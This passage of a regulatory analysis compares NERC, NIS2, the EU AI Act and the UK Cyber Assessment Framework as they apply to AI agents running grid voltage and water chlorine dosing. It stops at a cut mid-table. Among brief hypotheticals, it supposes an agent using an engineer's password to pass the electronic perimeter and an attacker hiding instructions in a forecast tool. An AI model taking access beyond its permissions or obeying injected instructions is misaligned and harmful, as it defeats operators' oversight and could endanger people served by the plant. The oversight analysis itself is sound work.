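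A certified person does not have to approve every command, however. Automatic generation control has adjusted power stations every few seconds for decades, and CIP-010-5 covers certain systems that can disconnect 300 megawatts or more of demand "without human operator initiation". The standards treat such automation as equipment, and a human operator remains responsible for the grid. The voltage agent could presumably be treated the same way.

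PER-003 would therefore prevent a power company from leaving a transmission control room to an agent overnight, while the codes discussed so far have no equivalent rule for a water works. But one certified operator could satisfy PER-003 while supervising an agent that makes a decision every minute, because the standard doesn't limit how much automation one person may oversee. It also doesn't require the exam to cover the agent's weaknesses.

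A stricter arrangement would follow the rule for trainees, which lets an uncertified person do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps ultimate responsibility. NERC wrote the rule for staff, but a company could treat a new agent the same way during its first months, provided the agent made only a few switching decisions an hour.

PER-003 also leaves out companies that only operate power stations. A firm running 40 wind farms from one room doesn't need certified system operators, and the farms may all be low impact. An agent there could have a good deal of freedom, with few binding rules on changes to the agent.

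### NERC, FERC and industry on AI

NERC has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. The American Public Power Association reports that the paper links interest in these tools to the growing complexity of the grid. In 2024, NERC submitted *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* to the US Department of Energy, focusing on AI's potential benefits for reliability. Neither document imposes a duty on companies that use AI agents.

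NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) reviews the standards against emerging risks, and its brief also included AI. It mentions AI as one area where companies are adopting cloud systems. Its main proposals for changing the standards concern multi-factor authentication, traffic over public telecoms networks and faster work on cloud services. These are sensible priorities for a grid where many remote connections still lack a second factor. All three would make it harder for an intruder to take over an agent, but they wouldn't help a company decide whether a reworded prompt needs approval.

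FERC has recently paid more attention to the electricity AI consumes. Its annual reliability conference in October 2026 focused on demand from data centres, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026). When the equipment maker GE Vernova asked FERC to address cloud deployment in the virtualisation order, FERC replied that this was outside the proceeding's scope.

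ERCOT and Alrich, both from the industry, favour using AI to advise human operators. Alrich argues that an LLM should never control or monitor the grid, because nobody can fully audit it or be sure that a fault has been permanently fixed. In Alrich's view, the grid needs 100% certainty that an agent won't invent an emergency and switch off a line. That standard is too strict, since human operators and conventional equipment don't meet it either, which is why engineers design the grid to survive the sudden loss of a line. The objection is much stronger for an agent that could switch off several lines at once, but a company could forbid that in the gate without auditing the model.

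### Does an incident require malice?

According to Georgoulis's *Cyber Security Incidents*, NERC defines a cyber security incident as a "malicious act or suspicious event" that compromises or disrupts certain protected systems, or attempts to. The event doesn't have to be malicious, but it must at least look suspicious. If it actually compromises or disrupts one of those systems, it becomes a reportable incident, and CIP-008 gives the company one hour to report it. The company has until the end of the next day to report a failed attempt.

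If an outsider plants a false reading that makes the voltage agent switch off a capacitor bank, the act is malicious and clearly meets the NERC definition. If the agent finds an engineer's password and uses it to get through the electronic perimeter, the event is at least suspicious, so it probably meets the definition too. This answer is clearer than the one Singapore's Act gives, because the NERC definition doesn't depend on who had lawful authority.

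Suppose instead that the agent makes an honest mistake, misreading a situation and lowering the voltage too far while using only the permissions it has. An operator may find this suspicious at first, but not after seeing in the log what happened. The reporting clock starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred, so a company that investigates for two days and concludes that its agent made a mistake may never have to report it under CIP-008.

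NERC received only one qualifying report under CIP-008 for 2025, according to RTO Insider's *CIP* (2026). Control Global's *Why won’t NERC identify control system incidents as being cyber-related?* (2025) argues that a cyber incident need not be malicious, and that a skilled attacker can make an attack look like an equipment fault. The article's definition of a cyber incident is so broad that it would include many ordinary communication failures, but the possibility of a disguised attack is another reason to report first and work out the cause later.

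A large failure would still come to light because NERC's separate event-reporting standard, EOP-004, requires reports of events such as major losses of customer demand, generally within 24 hours and whatever the cause. But if the agent's mistake brought the voltage close to collapse and an operator corrected it in time, the mistake might go unreported.

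## The EU's NIS2 directive

Power and water companies in Europe also work under a binding security code, but it is much less specific than NERC's. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), usually called NIS2, requires them to manage risks from their computers, staff access and suppliers, and lets them choose most of the methods. These duties are broad enough to cover an AI agent, but there is no agreed test of whether an operator has controlled it well enough.

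### National laws and who enforces them

NIS2 is a directive, so each EU member state has to put its rules into national law. A waterworks therefore answers to its own country's law and authorities. Germany and France both missed the deadline of 17 October 2024 for passing these laws. Hessel and Schneider (2026), on the German technology site heise, report that Germany's provisions have applied since 6 December 2025. In France, the National Assembly had only begun to examine the bill by November 2026, according to Marchive's *NIS 2 est enfin arrivé à l'Assemblée* (2026). States may set stricter rules than NIS2, so one country could require tests for AI agents that its neighbour doesn't.

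NIS2 generally applies to medium-sized and large companies in the sectors it lists, including drinking water and electricity. Large companies in the most critical sectors are "essential entities", and most of the rest are "important entities". A waterworks with 120 staff and a yearly turnover of €30 million would be medium-sized and therefore an important entity, unless its government classed it as essential because a failure could seriously affect public health.

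Essential and important entities have the same security duties under NIS2, but they are supervised differently. Authorities can audit an essential entity regularly and inspect it at random. They act on an important entity only after evidence or other information suggests that it is not complying with the directive. A waterworks classed as important could therefore run an AI agent for years without an inspection, and the first one might come after the works had already supplied unsafe water.

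National law must set the maximum fine for an important entity at €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, or more, and for an essential entity at €10 million or 2%, or more, taking the higher figure in each case. For the works, the maximum would be at least €7 million, almost a quarter of its yearly turnover. Each member state decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies, which may matter for publicly owned water suppliers.

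### What the board has to approve

Under Article 20, a company's management body, usually its board, must approve the cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. National law must allow the board to be held liable if the company breaches Article 21, and must require board members to take training in cyber risks.

A board can't sensibly approve every new prompt, but it could approve the agent's level of authority, the limits in the gate and the person who may accept a new model. A board might instead sign a general policy on automation without learning that an LLM sets the chlorine dose. That might pass a quick audit, but board members would find it hard to defend themselves after an accident.

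### What Article 21 requires

Article 21 contains the main duty, which is to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to network and information systems. Companies must consider the state of the art, relevant standards and cost, as well as their own size and how likely and severe an incident would be. Their measures must cover at least ten areas. These matter most for an agent:

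- asset management and access control
- security in buying, developing and maintaining systems
- supply-chain security, including relationships with direct suppliers
- business continuity, such as backups and disaster recovery
- procedures for checking whether the measures work

The article prescribes few technical means. It doesn't specify the fields in an inventory, define what counts as a change or name who must approve one. It also doesn't require a one-way data link, so the hosted agent that Singapore's clause 10.2.1 would block could comply with NIS2 if the works can show that the connection is safe enough.

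NIS2 deals with agents better than the more detailed NERC standards in one respect. It defines a network and information system to include the digital data that computers store or process in order to operate, which seems to cover an agent's model weights, prompt and saved notes. A power company might leave a prompt out of its CIP-010-4 baseline by calling it a setting, but the works could not use that argument to leave the prompt out of its risk management.

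The measures must also follow an "all-hazards approach". The directive's recitals, which explain its articles, list system failures and human error as hazards alongside malicious acts. The works therefore has to consider the agent's mistakes even when no hacker is involved.

### The detailed annex for digital providers

The annex to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) supplies much of the detail missing from Article 21. But it binds only certain digital providers, including cloud, data centre and managed service companies, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks, so it does not directly bind water or power companies. The EU set detailed common rules for these digital providers because they work across borders.

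The last column of this table shows how the annex would affect the works' agent if the works adopted it voluntarily.

| Subject | Article 21 | Annex | The works' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Asset management | A complete, up-to-date inventory with a traceable history of changes | Shows when a model changed, if the model has its own entry |
| Changes | Security in maintenance | Document new releases, modifications and configuration changes, and test and assess them beforehand according to risk | Covers a new model and probably a reworded prompt |
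| Identity | Access control policies | A unique identity for every system and user | The agent has a system identity, separate from any person's |
| Suppliers' changes | Supply-chain security | Analyse the risks of changes to suppliers' products and services | Covers a hosted model, but perhaps only after the vendor has replaced it |

The rule on changes is wider than NERC's list of five items because it covers any software in operation and its configuration. The European Commission also lets companies decline a security patch if its disadvantages outweigh its benefits, provided they record why. That could give the works time to test a new model that its vendor offers as a security patch.

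The Commission wrote the annex for companies that don't run pumps, so it does not distinguish a configuration change from a setpoint move. The works would need to add its own rule that setpoint moves within the approved range count as normal operation.

With that addition, the annex is probably the best official starting point for a works, although an inspector could not fine a works merely for departing from it. NIS2 also requires ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to draw up advice on technical areas and existing standards that companies could use to meet Article 21. The European Commission says ENISA can give the digital providers risk assessments, tools and templates, but they must still identify their own risks. A template could help the works organise its file on the agent, but its engineers would still have to decide how low the chlorine can safely go after a storm.

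### Evidence that the risks are under control

Inspectors can ask for written policies, audit results and the evidence behind them. The works could offer its risk assessment of the agent, the version history of the model and prompt, the log of commands that the gate blocked, and records of days when operators ran the plant without the agent.

Evidence about the gate is the easiest to produce. Engineers could send it 1,000 commands outside its limits and show that it refused them all. The result would still hold if the model changed, as long as nobody altered the gate.

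Evidence about the agent's behaviour is weaker. Suppose a new model completes the 200-day replay suggested earlier without issuing a dangerous command. A common statistical rule puts the highest failure rate consistent with a clean test, at 95% confidence, at about three divided by the number of trials. Here that is 1.5% of days, so the works might still have five or six bad days a year. This assumes the recorded days are typical of the year ahead. To show fewer than one bad day a year, the works would need a clean replay of about 1,100 days, or three years of records.

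Article 21 doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. An inspector could reasonably accept the 200-day test if every chlorine value the gate allows is safe in all conditions, because a bad choice by the agent would then only waste money. But if safety depends on which value the agent picks, the test is much too short.

### Who answers for a vendor's new model

A waterworks is still responsible for its AI agent when a vendor hosts the model. According to the directive's recitals on EUR-Lex, a company's duties apply whether it maintains its own systems or outsources the work. If the vendor replaced the model overnight and the agent began to underdose the water, the supervising authority could ask the waterworks why it had not prevented this.

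NIS2 requires companies to consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier, the quality of its products and how securely it develops them. The company that trains an AI model may not be a direct supplier to the plant that uses it. If an integrator sells the plant an agent and rents the model from another company, the integrator is the direct supplier. The recitals suggest that companies could look further up the chain, but don't require it. The plant would therefore want the integrator to promise notice of any new model, whoever makes it.

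If the vendor counts as a cloud or managed service provider, the Commission's annex can bind it, and it would have to assess a new release before putting it into service. Detailed rules on change control could therefore apply to the vendor that hosts the model but not to the waterworks that uses it. These rules might not protect the town much, because the vendor would be assessing risks to its own systems and might not know that a customer uses the model to control chlorine.

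### When the agent's own mistake is an incident

Article 6 defines an incident as an "event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data, or of services that network and information systems offer or give access to. The definition doesn't require an attacker, bad intent or a lack of authority. Companies must state in their first warning, where applicable, whether they suspect a malicious act, which would make little sense if only attacks counted.

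In the earlier case, the chlorine sensors drift, the agent lowers the setpoint too far, and the town drinks under-treated water for a day. This is probably an incident under NIS2, though the directive's wording leaves room for doubt. It probably isn't a cyber incident under Singapore's Act, and a comparable honest mistake on the power grid might never be reportable under CIP-008.

The computers provide a dosing service to the works, and the integrity of that service is arguably compromised when it no longer keeps the water safe. The drifting readings could also count as data that has lost its integrity. If the sensors were accurate and the agent chose badly, only the argument about the service would remain. A lawyer for the works could argue that people get their water through pipes, not a computer system, and that nobody altered any data. The all-hazards approach favours the broader reading,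 but a court could disagree.

Companies have to report only significant incidents. These are incidents that cause, or could cause, severe operational disruption or financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to other people. A day of under-treated water could make many people ill, so it would very likely qualify. The works would then have these deadlines:

- An early warning is due within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident.
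- A fuller notification, with a first assessment of severity, is due within 72 hours of becoming aware.
- A final report, including the likely root cause, is due within a month of the notification.

The works must also tell its customers, where appropriate, if the incident is likely to affect their service. It has longer to file the first report than the two hours Singapore allows or the one hour NERC allows, and it doesn't need to know the cause by then. The final report is harder because, to explain the root cause, the works would need to know which model, prompt and saved notes the agent was using that day. If the model is hosted, some of this information is in the vendor's records.

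The European Commission has set thresholds for what counts as a significant incident at a digital provider. They include a financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of yearly turnover, whichever is lower, and the potential to cause death or considerable damage to someone's health. These thresholds don't bind a water company, but the works could adopt the health criterion in its own procedures so that staff don't have to debate what "considerable" means during an incident.

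If the gate refuses a dangerous command, the event is probably a "near miss", which companies may report voluntarily without taking on extra obligations. ENISA receives anonymised summaries of reported incidents and near misses every three months. It could notice from these that several plants were having trouble with the same model, but only if companies choose to report their mistakes and name the model. Three-monthly summaries would also be far too slow if a vendor had just sent a faulty model to ten water works.

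### Whether flexible duties are enough for agents

There is a good case that NIS2 already accommodates agents. It covers an agent however the vendor packages it, and its all-hazards approach includes the agent's mistakes. Because companies must consider the state of the art, their duty can become stricter without an amendment as engineers develop better ways to test agents. NERC's virtualisation revision, by comparison, will have taken about a decade. Britain also assesses operators of essential services largely by outcomes.

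One objection to flexible duties is that they leave operators and supervisors without a common test. Suppose two waterworks use the same agent. One has a tested gate, independent sensors and three years of replayed data, while the other has a written policy and a security certificate from the vendor. Both could call their measures appropriate, and inspectors in two countries could reach different verdicts on the same file. A small waterworks could also argue that long tests cost too much for its size, although its customers are as vulnerable to bad water as anyone else's. The state of the art offers little guidance, because there is hardly any established practice for letting an LLM choose chlorine doses.

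NIS2's recitals encourage companies to consider AI where it would improve their security. This supports using AI to detect intruders, but gives little support for an agent meant to reduce chlorine use. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk AI, but a NIS2 inspector would still have to judge whether the works had met Article 21.

The flexible duty seems worth keeping, since a fixed list drafted in 2022 might well have left out prompts and agent memory. The gap is in how authorities would apply the duty, and they could narrow that gap without amending the directive. Article 21 already allows the Commission to write technical requirements for water and power companies, and a national authority could publish a description of the evidence it expects. A company that doesn't want to wait could write its own test and show it to the authority before giving the agent control.

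### The 2026 proposals to amend NIS2

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in January, would amend NIS2 mainly to simplify compliance. Its explanatory memorandum mentions AI only as a tool that hostile states use to scale up attacks, and its list of changes includes nothing about AI agents that operators run themselves.

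BILL's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures* (2026), a page on a legislative tracker, shows the proposal at its first reading in the European Parliament in June 2026. The only changes it lists to Article 6 are two new definitions, so the definition of an incident would apparently stay the same. Member states would have 12 months to put the amendments into national law after they enter into force.

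A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would let companies report incidents through a single entry point run by ENISA. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on the proposal on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the other EU institutions come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The entry point would make an agent's mistake easier to report, but the works would still have to decide whether it was an incident.

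Several of the January changes would affect agents indirectly. The European Commission wants to let companies show compliance with certificates of their overall cybersecurity. This would save paperwork, but a certificate for the whole organisation could easily give little information about an agent whose model changes every few months. The Commission would also class most small mid-caps, which are slightly larger than medium-sized companies, as important entities. More water works would then be exempt from routine inspections, and more agents could run unexamined until something went wrong.

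New guidelines on supply chains would aim to stop companies from passing undue obligations on to suppliers outside NIS2. The guidelines could usefully settle the debatable question of whether requiring a small AI company to give notice of a new model is undue.

The proposal would limit NIS2's coverage of electricity producers to companies that are large enough and have more than 1 megawatt of total capacity. A large enough firm using an agent to run 40 small wind farms would therefore have the full Article 21 duties, even though those farms might all be low impact under NERC's standards.

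The most important change for agents may be to the Commission's power to write detailed requirements. At present, member states can add their own rules to these requirements. McDermott's *New EU cybersecurity package* explains that they would lose this freedom wherever the Commission had specified the measures. A detailed act for the water sector could give every inspector in the EU the same test for an agent. But if the act left out prompts or memory, no member state could add requirements for them at its own waterworks until the Commission amended it.

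## The EU AI Act and changes approved in advance

NIS2 gives operators no agreed test for an agent whose behaviour changes after approval. The EU AI Act has a rule that suits such systems better, because it lets a supplier describe future changes at the outset, assess them once and then make them without a new assessment. The rule covers only AI that the Act classes as high-risk, and the high-risk duties for infrastructure start on 2 December 2027.

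### When AI in infrastructure is high-risk

Annex III to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the AI Act, lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These systems count as high-risk, according to *Recital 55*, because their failure could endanger life and health on a large scale. High-risk AI is legal but must meet extra requirements.

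The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, clarified what a safety component is. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them, whatever its purpose. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimisation or automation doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

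Recital 55 also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. An AI tool that only looks for intruders on the plant's network therefore falls outside point 2, even though an intruder it missed could poison a town's water. The exclusion would no longer apply if the tool could also stop a dosing pump when readings looked dangerous.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interpret these rules. They are not binding, and they predate the July amendment. Four points matter for an agent:

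- AI falls under point 2 only if a member state has formally identified its user as a critical entity under a separate directive on resilience.
- A safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. AI that only improves efficiency or cost doesn't count.
- A backup system that could prevent the harm counts against high-risk status.
- Linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system, so an operator can't avoid the rules by splitting an agent into sub-agents.

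The first point could exclude many plants. Under NIS2, any company identified as a critical entity is automatically an essential entity. The 120-person waterworks in the previous section was only an important entity, so it can't have been identified as critical. On the Commission's reading, its agent would not be high-risk under point 2 even if it controlled all the chlorine.

### Which versions of the agent would qualify

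The conclusions below assume that the state has identified the works as a critical entity. They are interpretations, because no court has ruled on the new definition.

| Version | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that only detects network intruders | No | Used solely for cybersecurity |
| Agent that plans pumping to save electricity | Probably not | Optimisation, with ordinary controllers and level alarms as backup |
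| Agent that sets chlorine, where every permitted value is always safe | Probably not | A bad choice only wastes money |
| Agent that sets chlorine, where safety depends on the value it picks | Probably | Its failure would endanger health |
| Agent that stops dosing when it detects danger | Almost certainly | Its purpose is protective |

The fourth row is open to dispute. Under-treated water harms people but leaves the pipes and pumps intact, so an agent that sets the chlorine dose doesn't obviously protect the "physical integrity" of anything. A vendor could use the Commission's draft guidelines to argue that its agent is only an optimiser. The amendment makes that argument much weaker, because it covers any AI whose failure would endanger health and, as law, takes precedence over draft guidelines.

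If the gate blocks every unsafe value, a faulty agent can't endanger anyone, so the agent probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act. The gate follows fixed rules that engineers wrote, so it is probably not an AI system under the Act. The Act might therefore impose no requirements on the gate, even though it protects the town. That is tolerable if the works tests the gate as thoroughly as its other safety equipment.

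According to the European Commission, having a human approve each command does not change the classification. The Act exempts some AI that only prepares information for a decision, but the Commission would not extend this exemption to a system that makes a specific recommendation. An agent that recommends that the operator lower the chlorine to 0.50 milligrams per litre could still be high-risk.

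It is unclear whether the Commission would classify such advice as high-risk. In its electricity examples, AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load or shutdowns, but not if it detects them for an operator to check. A grid company could have trouble telling which description fits a system it has bought.

### The duties for a system that acts

The AI Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops the AI system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. A plant that builds its own agent from a vendor's model would be both.

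A works could also become a provider by accident. Suppose it buys a general office agent and connects it to the chlorine setpoint. That changes the agent's intended purpose, and if the resulting system is high-risk, the works takes on the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendment, a vendor that clearly ruled out high-risk uses doesn't have to give the new provider its documentation. The works might then have to show that a model it can't inspect is safe.

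**Logging.** A high-risk system must automatically record events throughout its life, including those that help to identify a new risk or a substantial modification. The deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. That may be too short for an agent with memory. If the agent saved a bad lesson in January and it first caused harm in an August storm, the works could already have lawfully deleted the record of where the lesson came from.

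The Act's human oversight rules require the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limitations, override it and stop it safely. They don't require a person to approve every command, so an agent that acts alone within set limits could comply. At the works, a stop button should also trigger the fallback setpoints described earlier.

The Act requires the system to be robust to errors and faults, and suggests redundancy and fail-safe plans for this. The system must also resist attacks such as tampering with its training data. Under the amendment, a system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. This saves the provider duplicate work, but it doesn't prevent an agent from choosing a poor dose.

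If a system keeps learning, its provider must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs distort the system's future inputs. Suppose a learned controller retrains every month on the plant's recent records. Once it has held the chlorine near 0.42 for half a year, the records contain few examples of a higher dose, so the next version learns little about when one is necessary. The provider could keep a fixed set of records from storm days in the training data. An LLM agent that reads its own notes has a similar problem even if its model never changes.

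**Duties of deployers.** The works must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the agent and monitor its performance. Where the works controls the input data, it must keep those data relevant and representative, which would include replacing a drifting chlorine sensor. If it suspects a serious risk, it must tell the provider and the authority, and suspend use. A plant that can no longer run without its agent would find it very hard to suspend use.

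**Serious incidents.** The provider must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products. An incident is serious if the AI directly or indirectly leads to an outcome such as death, serious harm to health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider generally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for such an infrastructure disruption.

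These rules can apply even when there is no attacker. If drifting sensors led the agent to underdose the water and people became seriously ill, the provider would probably have to report it. If an operator corrected the dose before anyone fell ill, the event would probably not be a serious incident under the AI Act. NIS2 covers that case better, because an incident can be significant under that directive if it could have caused considerable damage.

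### The new start date

The high-risk duties were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Providers that follow official standards are presumed to comply. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk AI had come out, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The others are still in development and are likely to give more detail on how to test an agent.

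A plant that starts using an agent before December 2027 might avoid the Act's duties for longer. The duties apply to systems already in use by then only after a significant change in design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This gives operators a reason to install agents early and then leave them unchanged, even if a newer model would be safer.

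It may be hard to keep an agent unchanged for long, though. The AI Act's recitals treat a significant change as essentially the same as a substantial modification. An early agent has no initial assessment in which anyone could have planned its changes, so replacing its model could be enough to bring it under the high-risk rules.

### How a provider can plan changes in advance

Before selling a high-risk system or putting it into service, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Afterwards, Article 3(23) determines whether a change is a "substantial modification". It works in two steps:

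1. If the provider foresaw or planned the change in the initial assessment, the change is not substantial.
2. If not, the change is substantial if it affects the system's compliance with the technical requirements, or if it alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will stay compliant as it changes, and the instructions for deployers must list the planned changes.

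The three cases below assume that the agent at the works is high-risk.

A small learned controller retrains each month on plant data. The documentation fixes its inputs, outputs and training method. A new version goes live only if it completes the 200-day replay without issuing a dangerous command and its average dose stays within 0.03 milligrams per litre of the previous version's. Otherwise the old version keeps running.

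This plan fits the rule well because it specifies both what may change and how much performance may vary, so the provider can retrain the controller 12 times a year without a new assessment. If the provider had written only that it would "improve the model with new data", it would have specified very little, and an inspector could reasonably reject the plan. The plan would not cover a new river-turbidity sensor, because it fixes the inputs.

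If a vendor replaces the LLM behind the agent and the provider didn't plan for this, the provider has to assess whether the new model affects compliance, for example by making the agent less accurate or easier to manipulate. The provider might test the new model and find no clear difference, as in the flood-control simulation described earlier. But a short test can miss rare dangerous commands, so a cautious provider would treat the replacement as a substantial modification.

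The provider could try to plan for a replacement by writing that any model may replace the old one if it passes a set of tests. The definition seems to allow this, since it covers planned changes as well as changes to learning systems. But the provider would be approving a model nobody had built yet, based only on the tests. This seems defensible for a minor update to the same model if the tests are strict. For an entirely new model, a 200-day replay may not be enough evidence.

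Whether an agent needs a new assessment when it gains a tool depends mostly on what the tool can do. A tool that controls fluoride dosing changes the agent's intended purpose, so the agent needs a new assessment. A tool that reads a second weather forecast doesn't change that purpose, but it could still affect compliance because an attacker could hide instructions in the forecast. If the provider had listed and tested optional tools at the outset, switching one on would be a planned change.

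If the works substantially modifies a vendor's high-risk agent, the works becomes the provider of the modified system. An engineer who connects a single tool could therefore make the works responsible for the whole conformity assessment. The EU still requires the original provider to cooperate, for example by disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing.

### What the rule offers for adaptive systems, and its limits

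Under most of the codes discussed so far, approval applies to a particular version of a system. Article 43(4) lets a provider have a range of future versions assessed at once, along with the method for checking each one. Medical device regulators take a similar approach. This suits adaptive systems because it lets them change within assessed limits. It also helps with monitoring, since any change the assessment didn't cover is a reason to investigate.

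For infrastructure, changes are "approved in advance" only by the provider, which assesses its own system and its own list of future changes. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor. An authority can examine the documents later, perhaps after an accident. A provider could be tempted to describe its planned changes so broadly that nothing would ever count as unplanned.

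The rule covers conformity with the AI Act, but it doesn't give a system permission to act in a live plant. A retrained controller may still comply when one chlorine sensor is broken and a storm is approaching, even if that is a bad time to install it. A plant still needs its own change control to decide when a new version goes live and who can reverse it.

The rule works less well for an open-ended agent. Ten optional tools, each either on or off, allow 1,024 combinations. With three possible models there are 3,072, and testing each for an hour would take 128 days. This count excludes differences in prompts and memory, and an agent that writes its own tools could add ones that nobody had listed.

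A provider might do better to define classes of change. For example, it could allow any new tool that only reads numerical data and require a new assessment for any tool that can write to the plant. It could also fix the agent's permitted outputs in the gate. The provider would still need evidence that every tool in a class is safe enough, and for some agents that evidence may be impossible to produce.

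The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when a change makes a user responsible as a provider. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's advisory forum discussed AI agents in November as a possible subject for its work.

### Who holds which duty

The AI Act's duties would apply alongside the operator's cybersecurity duties under NIS2. If a vendor supplied the agent, the main tasks would divide as follows:

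| Task | AI Act | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and assess future changes | Vendor | Works, within its own risk management |
| Keep records | Vendor builds in the logs; works keeps those it controls | Works decides what it needs |
| Oversee the agent | Vendor designs the controls; works assigns trained staff | Board approves and oversees security measures |
| Accept a new version into the plant | No specific approval | Works, under its own procedures |
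| Report a serious incident | Works tells the vendor first; vendor reports to the market surveillance authority | Works reports to its cybersecurity authority |

After a poisoning, two organisations might therefore send separate reports to two authorities, one within 24 hours and the other up to 15 days later. If the works had built the agent itself, it might avoid most of the duplication. The AI Act exempts providers of Annex III systems from most incident reporting if they already have equivalent duties under other EU laws. It doesn't name those laws, so whether NIS2's duties are equivalent is debatable, particularly as the two laws define an incident differently.

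Unlike NIS2, the AI Act requires the company that makes the model to agree in writing with the provider on what information and technical access the provider needs. The 2026 amendment lets authorities fine either of them for failing to do so. But the Act doesn't expressly require the agreement to include notice of each new model version, or require the vendor to warn the works before each planned change. The works would still need to put both in its contract.

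## The UK Cyber Assessment Framework

Britain judges the security of its essential services using NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0*, which describes the outcomes a well-protected operator achieves and mostly leaves the methods open. Only two of its indicators deal with automated decisions. The works' agent could meet one of them with a good gate, but an LLM would probably fail the other.

### How assessors reach a verdict

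The framework has four objectives: managing security risk, protecting against cyber attack, detecting security events and limiting the harm from incidents. The NCSC divides these objectives into 14 principles, and the principles into 41 outcomes. An assessor marks each outcome as achieved, not achieved or, in some cases, partially achieved.

Each outcome has a table of short statements called indicators of good practice. An operator normally achieves the outcome only if every statement in the "achieved" column is true, and normally fails if any statement in the "not achieved" column is true. On asset management, for instance, an operator fails if its inventory is out of date. That outcome has no "partially achieved" column, so an operator gets no credit for an incomplete inventory.

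NCSC calls assessment "primarily a matter of expert judgement" and doesn't want assessors to treat the tables as a checklist. An operator can fail to meet an indicator if other measures make up for it. Operators can assess themselves, or an outside body such as the regulator or an NCSC-assured commercial firm can do it.

### What legal force it has

The binding law is the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which regulators enforce sector by sector. The framework isn't binding by itself, and NCSC has no regulatory powers. According to Health Business' *Cyber Assessment Framework updated in response to growing threat*, nearly all UK cyber regulators use the framework, as does GovAssure, the government's scheme for checking its own bodies.

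A regulator decides which outcomes matter most in its sector and how well operators should meet each one. The NCSC calls this set of targets a profile. An operator that misses a target hasn't automatically broken the law, but it has to persuade the regulator that its security is adequate anyway.

### The two indicators on automated decisions

NCSC released version 4.0 in August 2025. SC Magazine UK lists better coverage of AI-related risks among its four main changes. The consultancy Bridewell, in Bridewell's *Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) v4.0 Explained*, calls the AI changes "more modest" than some people had expected, which seems fair. The framework doesn't mention AI by name. It refers to "automated decision-making technologies", and does so in two indicators, both under system security:

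- Under secure by design (B4.a), operators "design and apply appropriate restrictions" to prevent actions that could harm the network and information systems behind the essential service.
- Under secure configuration (B4.b), the technology's operation is "well understood, and decisions can be replicated".

Only the indicator on restrictions is new. NCSC carried over the one on replication from version 3.2, according to the record of changes in its *Cyber Assessment Framework V4.0* (2025). Version 4.0 also adds "new or emergent technologies" to the reasons for carrying out or updating a risk assessment. Connecting an agent to the chlorine setpoint would surely count as one. Replacing the agent's model might not, but it is a technical change, which is another reason to update the assessment.

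Both indicators appear only in the "achieved" column. If a regulator's profile requires only "partially achieved" on these two outcomes, an operator can meet it without restricting its AI. This is realistic, since at least one health-sector profile has set that level for secure by design.

The wording on restrictions is also narrow, because it concerns harm to computer systems. An agent could underdose the water without harming any computer at the works. An assessor could reasonably read the indicator more broadly, since the framework exists to protect essential services. But the framework's section on risk management focuses on what attackers might do, so it covers an agent's mistakes less fully than NIS2's all-hazards approach does.

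### Security monitoring and process control

NCSC encourages automation in security monitoring. It suggests automating parts of threat hunting, the search for intruders that other defences have missed, and gives automatic quarantine of malware as an example of a suitable response. An AI tool that only raises alarms fits this guidance easily. Its mistakes waste staff time or leave an intruder undetected, but it can't change plant operations such as chlorine dosing.

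The difference becomes less clear when a monitoring tool can act. If it isolates any computer that behaves oddly, it could cut off the SCADA server, and operators would lose their view of the plant. The indicator on restrictions applies here too, and it would be sensible to let the tool isolate an office laptop but only raise an alarm about anything in the OT network.

The framework has no outcome specifically for AI that controls a process. It would help an assessor decide whether an attacker could take over the dosing agent, but not whether the agent doses well. The works could be rated "achieved" on all 41 outcomes even if the agent made poor choices after storms, so the works would still need the replay of recorded days and an independent chlorine sensor.

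### The water-works agent against the outcomes

The verdicts in the table are for an agent that acts alone within its limits, under a regulator that wants "achieved" throughout. They are interpretations, and an assessor could disagree with any of them.

| Outcome | Agent inside the OT network | Agent hosted by a vendor |
|---|---|---|
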